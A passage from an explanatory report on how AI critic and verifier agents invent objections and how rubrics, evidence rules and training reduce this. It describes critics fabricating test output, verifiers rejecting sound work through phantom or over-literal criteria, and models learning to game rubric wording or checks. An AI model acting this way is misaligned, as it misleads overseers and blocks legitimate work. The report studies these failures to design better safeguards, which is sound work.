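The evidence for mixing roles is modest. When two copies of Qwen3-32B debated the common-sense questions, accuracy ranged only from 82.0% to 83.9% depending on their roles. The pair scored 83.6% with no assigned roles, and one copy working alone scored 85.5%. When Qwen debated Llama, two troublemakers did best, at 82.1%, contrary to the general advice. Changing the judge's role made little difference. The number of agents sometimes mattered more. On a harder test of general knowledge, two copies of Qwen with no assigned roles scored 66.6%, and three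 scored 72.1%.

The troublemaker in these experiments also differs from a critic that must find flaws. The paper describes it as willing to disagree "when warranted", so it can accept a correct answer. The critics in Elasky and colleagues' follow-up could also accept correct answers, and they seldom invented objections.

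## Can an anchored rubric tell real objections from staged ones?

Designers who want to keep an adversarial critic can score its objections with an anchored rubric, a scoring guide that ties each level to an observable condition. A bare scale from 1 to 10 leaves the judge, whether a person or another model, to decide what a 7 means, so a confident tone, an alarming prediction or a long list can raise the score.

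Anchored rubrics come from workplace psychology. In 1963, Patricia Smith and L. M. Kendall published a method for rating nurses that grew into behaviourally anchored rating scales. Head nurses wrote examples of good and bad conduct, and a second group sorted them by the quality each seemed to illustrate. Smith and Kendall kept the examples that the second group sorted consistently. Someone writing a rubric for critics could similarly ask several people to grade sample objections, then rewrite any level they apply differently.

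### A five-level rubric for objections

This made-up rubric grades objections to code. An objection gets the highest level whose condition it meets, as long as it also meets the condition for every lower level from level 2 up.

| Level | Condition |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | The objection names no location or consequence, or a check has disproved it |
| 2 | It names a location and a consequence that would break the requirement |
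| 3 | It gives a specific input and the wrong result that input would produce |
| 4 | The critic has run that input and attached the output |
| 5 | A third party has reproduced the failure |

Suppose a critic raises three objections to the faulty `pass_rate`, in which line 7 uses `>` instead of `>=`:

| Objection | Level as written | Level after someone else runs the code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "This function has serious reliability problems and is not ready for use." | 1 | 1 |
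| "Line 9 divides by zero, so `pass_rate([], 50)` crashes." | 3 | 1 |
| "Line 7 leaves out students with exactly the pass mark. `pass_rate([50], 50)` should return 1, but the attached output is 0." | 4 | 5 |

A judge using a bare scale might have scored the crash highest, because crashes are serious. The rubric also rates it fairly high until someone runs the code. Levels 2 and 3 measure how easy an objection is to check, so they separate specific objections from vague ones, but not true ones from false ones.

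The rubric can also undervalue a sound suspicion. An experienced programmer may correctly sense that a design will fail but be unable to name an input that breaks it. Other kinds of work need different anchors. A contract can't be tested by running it, so level 3 might require the critic to name a clause, a situation and the loss that would follow.

### What the critic gains from each kind of report

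If a system counts only objections at level 4 or above, the critic gets no credit for ten vague complaints, however forcefully worded. The designer has to choose this rule, because adding up the levels instead would give ten level-1 complaints the same total as two reproduced failures.

A rubric can also give credit for a clean report. "Looks good" would score 1, while "no flaw found, after these checks" could score 5 if the critic listed its inputs and outputs and a third party got the same results. But with a pass mark of 50, a critic that tried only the marks 40 and 60 would have missed the bug in `pass_rate`, because the correct and faulty versions both give a pass rate of one half. The condition for a high score should therefore name the cases to cover, such as a mark equal to the pass mark.

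In the earlier algebra, a penalty for silence lowered the threshold for objecting. Paying $r$ points for a well-documented clean report raises it, so the critic should object only when

$$p>\frac{c+r}{b+c}.$$

Suppose a critic gains $b$ points for reporting a real flaw, loses $c$ for reporting a false one, and earns $r$ for a clean report. If $b$ and $c$ are both 1, the threshold probability above which the critic should report a suspected flaw is 50% when $r$ is 0 and 75% when $r$ is 0.5. When $r$ is 1, the threshold reaches 100%, and the critic earns no more by reporting a flaw it is certain of than by filing a clean report. A designer can avoid this by withdrawing the $r$ points from a clean report if the suspected flaw turns out to be real. The threshold then becomes $(c+r)/(b+c+r)$, which is two-thirds when all three values are 1.

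### How finely can a model grade?

Adding more levels doesn't necessarily make grading more precise. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), models' scores agreed best with people's on a 0–5 scale and worst on a 0–10 scale. This supports using a short scale, but it doesn't show whether describing the levels helps.

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) used Gemini 3 Flash to grade 100 chatbot replies. On four scales with labels such as "slightly" and "moderately" helpful, the model matched the reference label 38–58% of the time and came within one step 85–93% of the time. On a yes-or-no question about factual accuracy, it matched 87% of the time. The question format may not explain the difference, because the test had only one yes-or-no question and a language model had written the reference labels.

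A one-level error matters when an objection counts at level 4 but not at level 3. Since the levels in the example build on one another, a designer can replace the scale with separate yes-or-no questions, such as "Does the objection give an input and a wrong result?"

Words such as "partially" are especially hard to grade consistently. In another test by Rao and Callison-Burch, a model grading chemistry exam answers agreed with the human grader on only 5 of 32 answers about whether the student had partially explained a relationship, mostly because the model gave credit that the human had withheld. The model may have counted full explanations as partial ones too, since a full explanation contains a partial one. A rubric should specify whether an answer that meets a higher level can also meet a lower one.

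### Slack's Critic

Slack uses an anchored rubric in a working system that investigates security alerts. Dominic Marks of Slack describes the system in *Streamlining Security Investigations with Agents* (December 2025) and *Managing context in long-run agentic applications* (April 2026). When an alert comes in, a Director agent asks questions, and four Experts search data on access, cloud systems, code and known threats. A Critic then reviews the Experts' findings. The posts call the relationship between the Critic and the Experts "weakly adversarial".

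An early prototype used a single agent whose prompt told it to question its evidence, with mixed success. Slack got more predictable behaviour by making this a separate task. The Critic now scores each finding from 0 to 1, and Slack has published the distribution for 170,000 findings:

| Score | Label | Condition | Share of findings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9–1.0 | Trustworthy | Several sources support it and nothing contradicts it | 37.7% |
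| 0.7–0.89 | Highly plausible | One source corroborates it | 25.4% |
| 0.5–0.69 | Plausible | The evidence is mixed | 11.1% |
| 0.3–0.49 | Speculative | The evidence is poor | 10.4% |
| 0.0–0.29 | Misguided | There is no evidence, or the Expert misread it | 15.4% |

The top two conditions are good anchors because a judge can count sources. The line between "mixed" and "poor" evidence is less clear, and nothing in the rubric separates a 0.90 from a 0.92.

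This set-up gives the Critic little reason to invent problems, because a high score completes its task as well as a low one. The Critic also has four tools for checking how an Expert reached a finding. They show the query the Expert ran, the result it returned, the tools that Expert had, and the tools available to every Expert. These let the Critic discover when a search found nothing because the Expert looked in the wrong place.

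After scoring the findings, the Critic builds a timeline of events and lists at most three important gaps in the evidence. BMad Method's prompts, by contrast, set a minimum number of findings. Slack's maximum could still act as a target. The one timeline that Slack prints lists exactly three gaps, but a single example can't show whether this is typical.

In one case, the Critic inspected evidence the Expert had collected and noticed a password or similar credential exposed in a command, which the Expert had failed to report. The Director turned the investigation towards it, and Slack's staff passed the problem to the team responsible. The objection was genuine, but Slack chose the case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the Critic is right.

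The distribution doesn't show that either. The Critic rated 25.8% of findings below "plausible", but these are one agent's scores of other agents' work, and an overly harsh Critic could produce the same figure. For example, if only 10% of the findings were bad and the Critic caught them all, it would still reach 25.8% by also marking down about 18% of the sound findings.

Slack raises the worry that the review gives "a false sense of assurance". The company uses a stronger model for the Critic than for the Experts, tells the Critic to judge only the findings submitted, and relies on the timeline to remove findings that don't fit the rest of the evidence. The timeline may catch invented findings, but it could also increase false rejections, because it may exclude a true finding that contradicts the main story. Slack's analysts could test the review directly by grading a random sample of findings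 without seeing the Critic's scores.

### Requirements that nobody stated

When a model writes a rubric, it can add requirements that aren't in the task, so the rubric contains invented objections before anyone has looked at the work. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) call these phantom criteria in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*. They found them while building the Universal Verifier, which judges whether an AI agent has completed a task on the web.

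One task was to find a live music event in Nashville on Eventbrite, and then find songs by its performers on Spotify. An early rubric also gave points for three things the user hadn't asked for: ticket information, a link to the event and links to Spotify. The agent earned 5 of 9 points and failed. On a rubric without those three criteria, it again earned 5 points, but out of 6, and passed. Even an agent that did everything the user asked would have scored only 6 out of 9 on the first rubric, or 67%, which is below the 80% pass mark the researchers set for this kind of score in their experiments.

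A phantom criterion resembles Jin and Chen's "Added Requirement", but it can do more damage because it affects every piece of work the rubric grades. Rosset and colleagues told the model to include only what the task required. They also had it write the rubric before seeing the agent's work, because it had been tailoring criteria to what the agent did. Another rule stopped the verifier from deducting points repeatedly for the consequences of a single error.

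Even with a well-written rubric, the verifier was prone to nitpicking. It failed agents over points such as an unsupported remark that most Coursera courses are free to audit, so the lead researcher told it to separate nitpicks from critical failures. Later, an AI agent tuning the verifier added a rule that work scoring at least 95% on the rubric could fail only if the verifier named a specific critical problem. The paper calls this the agent's most effective single change, but the verifier's agreement with people also varied noticeably between runs with identical prompts, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

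The finished verifier was still strict. On 106 web tasks, it rejected 62% of the attempts that people had judged successful. After reading its reasons, those people changed 34 verdicts, 31 of them from success to failure, which lowered the figure to 35%.

Some of the verifier's objections were clearly real. One person had approved an agent's choice of the cheapest Porsche that met certain conditions, then looked again and saw a cheaper one in the search results. Other people may simply have deferred to a detailed critique. The experiment can't show how many did, so the true rate of false rejections is unknown.

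### Reading the criteria too strictly

A model can also apply a stated requirement more literally than a person would. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) tested a verifier called Sauron on 100 tasks performed by an AI personal assistant. Sauron checks each criterion against the assistant's recorded actions and the files it left behind. When Sauron ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, its judgments differed from human ones on 65 of 2,586 criteria.

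In 48 of those 65 cases, Sauron applied the criterion more strictly than people did. It rejected work that people accepted in 34 of them. For example, one criterion required a billing date of May 22, 2026, and Sauron rejected "May 22" because the year was missing. In the other 14, it judged that the assistant had broken a prohibition that people thought did not apply. Sauron was more lenient than people in only six cases.

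Those 34 rejections were under 2% of the roughly 1,800 criteria that people considered satisfied. But a typical task had about 26 criteria, so a system that required all of them to be met would reject about 40% of faultless work if the errors were independent. Errors probably cluster in certain tasks, which would lower the figure.

In 62 of the 65 cases, the dispute was about what the criterion meant, so better evidence would not have settled it. The rubric's author could have prevented some of the disputes by stating tolerances, for example that a date needs no year when the year is obvious.

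Models were much harsher in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025). Three judge models agreed with human experts 89–98% of the time when the experts said a rubric item was violated, but only 22–49% of the time when the experts said it was satisfied. The paper suggests that models and people treat partly fulfilled items differently. The models and tasks differed from those in the Sauron study, so the gap between the two results has no single clear cause.

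Models also disagree with one another more on criteria that call for judgment. Rao and Callison-Burch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash grade reports by three AI research systems, using 931 yes-or-no criteria. The two models disagreed on 21.5% of the judgments. The rate was 27.9% for criteria that called for critical analysis, such as assessing strengths and limitations. It was 14–15% for criteria about listing items or depth of coverage, though these groups were small and the researchers sorted the criteria by keyword.

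In three-quarters of the disagreements, Gemini accepted something that Claude rejected, so the same rubric can be stricter or more lenient depending on the judge. The comparison had no human grader, so it can't show which model was right. It suggests that a rubric for critics will work less consistently if it depends on judging whether a flaw is "important" than if it requires an input and an output.

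Clarifying a rubric's disputed criteria may not make AI judges agree more with human experts. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had five models apply rubrics to three kinds of text, and one of the models then clarified the criteria they disagreed on most. For news summaries, agreement among the judges rose by 0.069 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but their agreement with human experts showed no detectable change. For medical conversations and general chat, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the researchers' criteria. Agreement among judges therefore isn't enough to show that a rubric catches invented objections, so designers need to test it on matched pairs.

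### Imitating a high level

A critic can also learn the wording that earns a high level. It could write "running `pass_rate([], 50)` produced a crash" and paste in a made-up error message without running anything. A judge that reads only the critic's text would have to award level 4.

Sanayei and colleagues showed how badly such a judge can perform. They made 637 pairs of agent records, one faulty and one clean, with faults that included fabricated claims and actions that had silently failed. They then gave different judges different amounts of information:

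| Judge | Faulty records it got right | Clean records it got wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Autorubric, agent's final response only | 51% | 68% |
| Autorubric, with the full record of actions | 84% | 13% |
| Sauron | 97% | 2% |

When the judge saw only the response, it wrongly flagged clean records more often than it caught faults in faulty ones. The task was especially hard because many of the faults were visible only in the record of actions. But a judge faces the same problem when it reads a critic's claim to have run a test and cannot see whether the critic ran it.

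Training critics on rubric scores could make imitations of real objections more common. Rao and Callison-Burch trained a small model using rubric scores as rewards. Its scores improved most on criteria about style, phrasing and format, while it still failed some criteria about content and facts. The model was not a critic, and it was not cheating, because users had asked for those styles and formats. Still, a critic trained on the five-level rubric might learn to name a line and an input before it learned to find real bugs.

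The safest anchors are conditions that the critic can't meet just by writing something. Level 5 qualifies, provided that the third party both runs the test and records the level.

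## Does requiring checkable evidence stop invented objections?

Requiring checkable evidence stops many invented objections, provided that someone other than the critic checks it. Under this rule, an objection counts only if it comes with evidence that can be verified, such as an input that makes a program fail or an exact quotation from a contract. If a critic writes "this may miscount in some cases", the system ignores the remark until the critic supplies a case. The rule works well for code and mathematics, where a small piece of evidence can settle a dispute, but much less well for questions of design and ethics.

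### A claim and a witness

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the rule to compare models on mathematics that people can no longer mark reliably. Someone who can't certify a 50-page proof can often still check whether a particular step fails.

In their scheme, a critique consists of a claim $c$ and a witness $w$, which is the evidence for the claim. A counterexample, a failing test or a contradiction between two lines can serve as a witness. A verifier $V$, who may be a person or a model, examines the witness against the question $q$ and the answer $a$, and has a fixed budget $B$ of time or effort:

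$$\text{Check}_V(w; q, a, B) \in \{\text{UPHELD}, \text{REJECTED}, \text{UNRESOLVED}\}$$

The critique is valid only if the result is UPHELD. The definition also requires a sound verifier, meaning one that never upholds a false witness, so an upheld critique proves that the answer is wrong. An answer with no upheld critique may still be wrong, because these particular critics may have missed a flaw.

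A critic gets no reward for an invented objection if the verifier is sound. But unless the system also penalizes rejected objections, the critic may still submit dozens and use up the verifier's budget.

Marro and colleagues tried the scheme on eight models. Each model wrote a question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, the others answered, and the questioner either accepted each answer or submitted a critique. Models outside the exchange judged the critiques, and people decided when those judges disagreed. The questioners accepted 1,201 answers and objected to 618, and only 25 of the objections failed.

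That is a low rate of false objections, but the experiment had no comparison group of critics who could object without a witness. Critics also had many real errors to find, since four of the eight models answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. Judges were instructed to treat a concession by the answerer as confirmation of the objection. Models sometimes concede to false criticism, so a few invented flaws may have been counted as real.

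### Checking an alleged race condition

Suppose a critic reviews the correct `pass_rate` and reports a race condition, a fault that appears only when simultaneous operations interfere with each other. It claims that two simultaneous calls share the counter `passed`, so one class's passes can end up in another's result. Race conditions are common and hard to reproduce, so a cautious programmer might rewrite the function just in case.

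Under the rule, "there may be a race condition" has no witness and doesn't count. The critic therefore has to be specific. It names a class with marks of 40 and 60, another with marks of 70 and 80, and a pass mark of 50. It also gives an order of events:

1. The first call counts its one pass and pauses just before line 9.
2. The second call sets `passed` to 0 and counts two passes.
3. The first call resumes, divides those two passes by its own two marks, and returns 1 instead of 0.5.

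The verifier can now use a debugger to pause the first call before line 9, run the second call and let the first one finish. The calls return 0.5 and 1. Both results are correct because each call creates its own `passed` on line 5. The verifier rejects the objection, so the programmer never has to deal with it.

If the verifier had only run the two calls together 10,000 times, without controlling their timing, and seen no failure, the right verdict would have been UNRESOLVED rather than a rejection. Those runs could have missed a rare fault.

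### Asking the critic to refute a claim

The prompt can build in the same rule. Instead of asking for flaws, a refutation prompt gives the critic a claim to attack, and accepts a failed attack as a result. For `pass_rate` it might read:

> Try to prove that this function does not meet its requirement. For each defect, quote the part of the requirement it breaks, and give an input, the correct result and the result you observed. If you suspect a defect but cannot demonstrate it, mark it "unresolved" and name the check that would settle it. If you cannot break the function, answer "no defect found" and list what you tried.

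The last two sentences give the critic acceptable ways to finish without a proven flaw, and the list of attempts lets a programmer check a clean report.

It is unclear how much this wording helps by itself. A critic can invent an "observed" result as easily as a flaw, so someone still has to run the code on the inputs. Some models also reject a lot of correct code even when the question is neutral.

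### Running the critic's own repair

Jin and Chen found a way to get a test out of a critic that offers only an opinion. Their longest prompt asked a model that rejected a program to supply a corrected version. Their Fix-guided Verification Filter runs both versions on the tests that come with the benchmark, and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the requirement. It then keeps or reverses the rejection:

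| Original program | Proposed fix | What the filter does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passes | Passes, with the same outputs | Reverses the rejection, because the fix was unnecessary |
| Passes | Fails | Reverses the rejection, because the fix broke working code |
| Fails | Passes | Keeps the rejection |
| Fails | Fails | Uses only the benchmark's tests and lets the model judge again, up to twice; keeps the rejection if that settles nothing |

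If a model rejects the correct `pass_rate` and replaces its loop with `sum`, the outputs match and the filter reverses the rejection. If the model rejects the faulty version and changes `>` to `>=`, the result depends on whether any test includes a mark equal to the pass mark. If one does, the original fails and the rejection stands. Without such a test, both versions pass with identical outputs, and the filter approves a faulty program that the model had correctly rejected.

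These are the averages for five models:

| Test set | False rejections before | False rejections after | Missed bugs before | Missed bugs after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HumanEval | 54.8% | 16.3% | 3.7% | 4.6% |
| MBPP | 69.0% | 28.9% | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| QuixBugs | 51.0% | 24.0% | 14.5% | 16.5% |

The filter removed more than half of the false rejections on every test set and let through few extra bugs. The share of bugs missed rose most on QuixBugs, where the tests are often shallow, according to Jin and Chen.

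The results overstate how useful the filter would be in most real reviews. The benchmarks supply tests that the correct programs already pass, and a team with such tests could run them and skip the reviewer. A fairer trial would use only the tests that GPT-4o wrote.

It is also odd that so many false rejections survived, because a correct program passes the benchmark's own tests. Something else must have kept those rejections in place, most likely a mix of generated tests that were stricter than the requirement and reviews that offered no usable fix. Jin and Chen don't say how many cases each cause explains.

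### Quotations that a program can check

A program can't run a contract or a research paper the way it runs code, but it can check whether a quotation appears in the text. In *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) used this to find out how often human reviewers are wrong. They split the reviews of 101 papers from NeurIPS 2021, a large machine-learning conference, into separate claims and had the model Grok 4.5 check each claim against the reviewed paper.

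Grok could call a criticism refuted only if it quoted at least eight consecutive words from the paper. Software then searched for the quotation and downgraded the verdict if the paper didn't contain it. In one case, a reviewer was surprised that a paper did not mention a study of imitation learning, and Grok quoted a sentence from the paper that discussed the study.

Grok refuted 18.2% of 5,527 concrete claims by human reviewers, meaning claims that could be settled by reading the paper under review. People evidently raise false objections too, not just AI critics. Grok refuted claims just as often when a second, independent committee had also raised them.

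The true rate may be lower because the reviewers had read the submitted manuscripts, while Liu and colleagues had only the final versions. About 89% of the refuted claims depended on something being missing, and authors may have added it in response to the review.

Here, whoever wanted to dismiss the objection had to provide a quotation. This is the only workable arrangement for a complaint about an omission, because a critic can't quote a passage that doesn't exist. To uphold such a complaint, Grok had to list at least three terms it had searched for without success.

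That left no way to uphold other kinds of criticism. If a reviewer correctly reported a wrong number in a table or a faulty step in a proof, the complaint was left undecided. Grok neither upheld nor refuted 48% of the concrete claims. Discarding every undecided complaint would have thrown away real flaws along with invented ones.

### Statistical tests of a criticism

Some flaws show up only as a pattern in data. In *CriticAL*, Li, Vajipey and colleagues (2024) built an early critic for statistical models, which are mathematical descriptions of how data might have arisen. Their critic, which ran on GPT-4 Turbo, had to write each criticism as a short Python function that measures some feature of the data. For a model of radon, a gas that seeps into houses from the ground, the function might measure how much more the readings vary in basements than on first floors.

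Software then generates $m$ artificial datasets from the statistical model and applies the function $T$ to each of them and to the real data $Y$:

$$p = \frac{\text{number of artificial datasets } Y_i \text{ with } T(Y_i) \geq T(Y)}{m}$$

A small $p$ means the model rarely produces data with a value as high as the real data's, which supports the criticism. Because software calculates $p$, the critic can't simply assert it.

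A critic that tries enough functions will eventually get a small $p$ by luck. With 24 independent functions and a threshold of 5%, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 71%. Li and colleagues therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which keeps that chance to about 5%. It multiplies each $p$ by the number of functions, so every extra criticism raises the standard of evidence for all the others.

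The correction worked in simulations. When the data came from the statistical model, the share of runs with a false alarm stayed close to the chosen threshold. When Li and colleagues used a model that was wrong in a known way, their critic detected the problem more often than standard checks of the mean and variance did, at the same false alarm rate.

They also compared critics with and without the tests. They made up radon readings that depended on uranium levels and the floor of the house, then gave both critics a statistical model that left out the floor. The data also included two irrelevant columns, county and soil. The ordinary language-model critic gave generic advice, and another model that followed this advice often added every available column. Five of the statistical critic's 20 criticisms passed the test. Four correctly identified the missing floor variable, and the fifth described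 a real problem without finding its cause.

This method needs a statistical model that can generate artificial data, so it can't be used on most of the work that critics review. A small $p$ also doesn't mean a flaw is important, since a large enough dataset will expose trivial differences.

### A second agent that asks for evidence

When no program can do the checking, another agent can demand evidence from the reviewer. Qiu and Gill did this in Adversarial Review, the system whose critic dropped a correct objection because the reviewer sounded confident.

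A main agent writes the code, which then does not change while a reviewer and a critic exchange text for up to five rounds. The critic must judge whether each reported bug is real and whether the reviewer missed any. Once the two agree, the main agent edits the code and a new review begins. If they agree immediately that there are no flaws, the process stops.

All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Adversarial Review solved 87% of the 105 programming tasks, and MARS, the strongest rival, solved 82%. MARS uses three reviewers who never see one another's work and a fourth agent who combines their reports. An agent that criticised and revised its own code solved 77%, which was no better than using no review.

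Writing useful reviews was harder. Qiu and Gill ran the systems on 100 real code changes, and GPT-5.2 compared the resulting comments with those of human reviewers. The score, F1, combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1.

| System | F1 |
| --- | --- |
| Adversarial Review with an evidence rule | 0.533 |
| Two separate reviewers | 0.503 |
| MARS | 0.501 |
| One reviewer | 0.495 |
| Adversarial Review without the rule | 0.457 |

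The original version came last. Its critic could only agree or disagree, and the pressure to agree led to both dropped bugs and padded lists. The evidence rule split disagreement into two kinds, neither of which the reviewer could answer just by sounding confident. If the critic cited code that contradicted an objection, the reviewer had to revise or drop it. If the critic said the objection was plausible but unproven, the reviewer had to find code that confirmed or refuted it.

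Changing only the prompts raised F1 by 0.076. But Qiu and Gill wrote the rule after studying failures on this benchmark and then measured it on the same 100 changes, so the gain may be smaller on other changes. F1 doesn't show whether the reviewers invented fewer bugs or found more real ones. It also counts a correct comment against a system if no human made the same comment.

The rule also has a gap, because it requires more evidence only when the critic disagrees. If the critic endorses an invented bug, the reviewer keeps it.

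In a third test, on 500 real bug reports and feature requests from open-source projects, Adversarial Review solved 75.2%, compared with 72.6% for MARS and 71.6% without review. It used about 4.5 times as many tokens as working without review. This test used the version without the evidence rule, so it supports having a critic but doesn't measure the effect of requiring evidence.

### Real evidence for a bad objection

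A critic can meet the rule with genuine evidence that doesn't support its claim. For example, it could back up the alleged crash in `pass_rate` by quoting line 9, `share = passed / len(marks)`, word for word. That line does divide by the length of the list, and an automatic quotation check would accept the quotation, but lines 3 and 4 make the crash impossible.

The eight-word rule has the same limit. Software confirmed that Grok's quotations were in the papers, but Grok alone decided whether they answered the criticisms. Liu and colleagues tested that judgment by taking 25 sentences from one paper and claiming that the paper omitted each of them. Grok had to reject each claim when checking that paper and accept it when checking an unrelated one, and it got 48 of 50 right. These cases were easy because each claim used almost the same words as the sentence that would refute it, whereas a quotation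 that only seems relevant would be harder to judge.

Invented evidence, such as a made-up error message, is easier to catch, because the verifier can run the input. The statistical critic and the filter for code both avoid the problem by having the model propose a test and separate software produce the result. The verifier must use the same version of the code and the same set-up as the critic, or it may fail to reproduce a real bug and reject it.

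The hardest case is a reproducible test of something nobody asked for. Suppose the critic returns to `pass_rate` with a different race condition, in which another part of the program empties the list of marks after line 3 has checked it. Line 9 then divides by zero, and anyone can reproduce the crash. But the requirement doesn't mention a list that changes while the function is reading it. The evidence is sound, and whether it shows a flaw depends on how the programmer intends to use the function.

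Acting on such an objection can break working code. One of Qiu and Gill's tasks was to add one option to the table-writing code in Astropy, an astronomy library. The reviewer asked what would happen if a user called the reading function separately. The critic didn't dismiss this as out of scope, so the main agent added a new reading method and removed an existing setting. The resulting code failed the project's hidden tests. The agent working without a reviewer made a smaller change that passed.

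Jin and Chen suggest asking the critic to cite the exact clause of the requirement that the code violates and to give a concrete counterexample. The critic that objected to the changing list would have no clause to cite. This makes invented requirements much easier to spot, although a critic could still cite a vague clause such as "must be robust" to support almost any objection.

### Concerns that no test can show

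Many valid objections can't be backed by checkable evidence. An engineer may expect a design to become unmanageable in two years, or a reviewer may think that a hiring tool treats applicants unfairly even though it meets its specification. Marro and colleagues limit their scheme to fields where errors leave checkable traces, and warn against extending it to areas such as ethical reasoning and policy analysis.

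The peer-review study suggests how much a strict rule would lose. Besides the concrete claims, Grok checked 1,776 evaluations, such as a reviewer's opinion that the techniques were only a small advance, and could neither uphold nor refute 79% of them. Some were probably unfair, but a journal that ignored them all would give up much of what it asks reviewers for.

An "unresolved" category keeps these concerns without treating them as proven. An entry is useful only if it identifies what is missing and who could supply it. The team can't act on "This design may not scale," but it can run a test if the entry reads "Nobody has tested this with more than 100 users, and the launch will bring 10,000." For the hiring tool, the entry might name the affected group and the manager who has to decide what counts as fair treatment, since evidence can inform that decision but not settle it.

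The category also separates what the team knows from what it does next. If a safety test is required and nobody has been able to run it, the team can delay the release without claiming the product is unsafe.

A critic under pressure to produce objections can file invented ones as unresolved. Its incentive to do so depends on how unresolved entries are scored. Suppose a proven flaw earns 1 point, a false objection loses 1, and an unresolved entry earns half a point. The critic then scores best by filing every baseless worry as unresolved. It should even file a suspected bug that way unless it is more than 75% sure of it, because the half point is certain and a false objection would lose a point. An unresolved entry should therefore earn nothing until someone confirms it.

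Removing the points isn't enough if unresolved entries automatically block a release, because the critic can still block it without evidence. A person should decide which entries justify a delay. Limiting the number of entries would also help, because the critic would have to pick its most important concerns.

People and agents whose work is being criticized can also abuse the category. An author who doesn't want to fix a real bug can call it unresolved, and a verifier with a tiny budget will leave real bugs unresolved unintentionally. Qiu and Gill address the risk of abuse in their prompt, which instructs the critic to use "unproven" to request evidence, not to suppress a finding. Marro and colleagues drop unresolved cases from their rankings, which is fair in a contest between models, but a team that did the same with bug reports would ship the bugs. Each unresolved entry needs an owner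 who must settle it or accept the risk by a set date.

Those dates also let the team track how the entries turned out. If a critic has filed 200 unresolved concerns and later checks have confirmed 60, its concerns are worth reading, but if the checks have confirmed none, the team can reasonably stop reading them.

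## Can critics be trained to raise only real objections?

Training can make a critic less likely to invent objections if the reward depends on whether the flaws it reports are real. An evidence rule only discards a bad objection after the critic has raised it. Both need a checker, though, and a critic in training can learn to exploit the checker's mistakes.

### CriticGPT and its planted bugs

An early attempt was OpenAI's CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticise code written by ChatGPT. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had contractors insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each one as if they had caught it in a review. The contractors also checked that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three tries, then ranked several critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a second model to predict these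 rankings, and trained CriticGPT to write critiques that this model scored highly.

The planted bugs gave contractors something definite to look for, so they agreed more often about which critique was better. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse.

CriticGPT caught far more planted bugs than human reviewers, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program. On bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But CriticGPT produced many more nitpicks and invented bugs than the human reviewers, though fewer than ChatGPT. People who edited CriticGPT's draft instead of starting from nothing produced fewer of them than CriticGPT alone, but more than people working without it.

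In one sample, CriticGPT reviewed a program that was supposed to open only files inside a directory called `/safedir`. It correctly warned that the program compared only the start of the path, so files in a directory with a similar name would get through. It also complained that the program opened files only for reading, although the task hadn't asked for anything more.

The reward probably explains some of this. It measured how much contractors would like a critique and did not require a test to confirm the alleged bugs. CriticGPT also had little practice with bug-free code, because most of its training code contained a bug.

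McAleese and colleagues also built a search method that trades real bugs against invented ones. A critique from CriticGPT is a series of quoted passages, each followed by a comment. The search forces the model to start another quotation, samples four continuations, keeps the best two and repeats this for four rounds. It then picks the critique with the highest value of

$$\text{predicted rating} + \lambda \times \text{number of quoted passages}.$$

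A higher $\lambda$ favours longer critiques, which catch more real bugs and contain more invented ones. The researchers tried four settings, which produced averages of two, three, four and five quoted passages. Forcing a new comment resembles a quota, but the search can still choose a short critique at the end. They did not know which setting would be best for training other models.

CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT answers that one person had rated flawless, most of which weren't code. When it reported a problem, a second person agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a critique, second raters marked down only 6% of such answers. CriticGPT evidently found faults that people had missed, but about three-quarters of its reports made no substantial difference to the rating.

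OpenAI has since built a reviewer for its coding agent, Codex. Maja Trębacz, who devised CriticGPT's search method, described it in a talk, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025). The reviewer checks every proposed change to OpenAI's own code, and over 80% of developers' reactions are positive. In a post with the same title, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) present automated review as one of several safeguards, alongside monitoring a model's reasoning and actions.

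ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), a summary of that work, reports that OpenAI favoured precision over recall to keep developers' trust, and that developers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. Developers' approval and edits don't measure precision, because a developer may like a false objection or edit sound code to satisfy it. Trębacz also warns that developers may rely on the reviewer too much, and that models may learn to game its checks.

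### Putting correct code into the training data

A newer experiment, *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), makes half of its training programs correct so that the model does not learn to call everything buggy. Each buggy program is a correct program with a single change, such as one comparison swapped for another. The model either answers "CORRECT" or gives a counterexample, which software runs on both the program under review and a correct reference version.

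The critic earns $r$ points for a counterexample that exposes a bug and nothing for one aimed at a correct program. Answering "CORRECT" earns 0.3 points whether or not the program is correct. By the earlier calculation, a counterexample is worth offering only if its chance of working exceeds $0.3/r$, or 30% if $r$ is 1. The earlier test `pass_rate([50], 50)` would earn $r$ points because it exposes the bug in the faulty `pass_rate`.

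Before training, the small Qwen model used in this experiment labeled only 71% of the correct programs as correct, and only 61% of its counterexamples were valid.

Training can also teach a model to invent bugs even when it hasn't been asked to act as a critic. *PreciseCoder* (2026) found this in models that learn debugging from unit tests, which are short automatic checks of a program's behaviour. The tests score the finished program, so a model isn't penalized for needless edits if the program still passes. *PreciseCoder* instead rewards the precision and recall of the edits. Its models passed tests about as often as conventionally trained ones and did less damage to projects whose bugs someone had already fixed.

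### The loophole in DeepSeek's first reward

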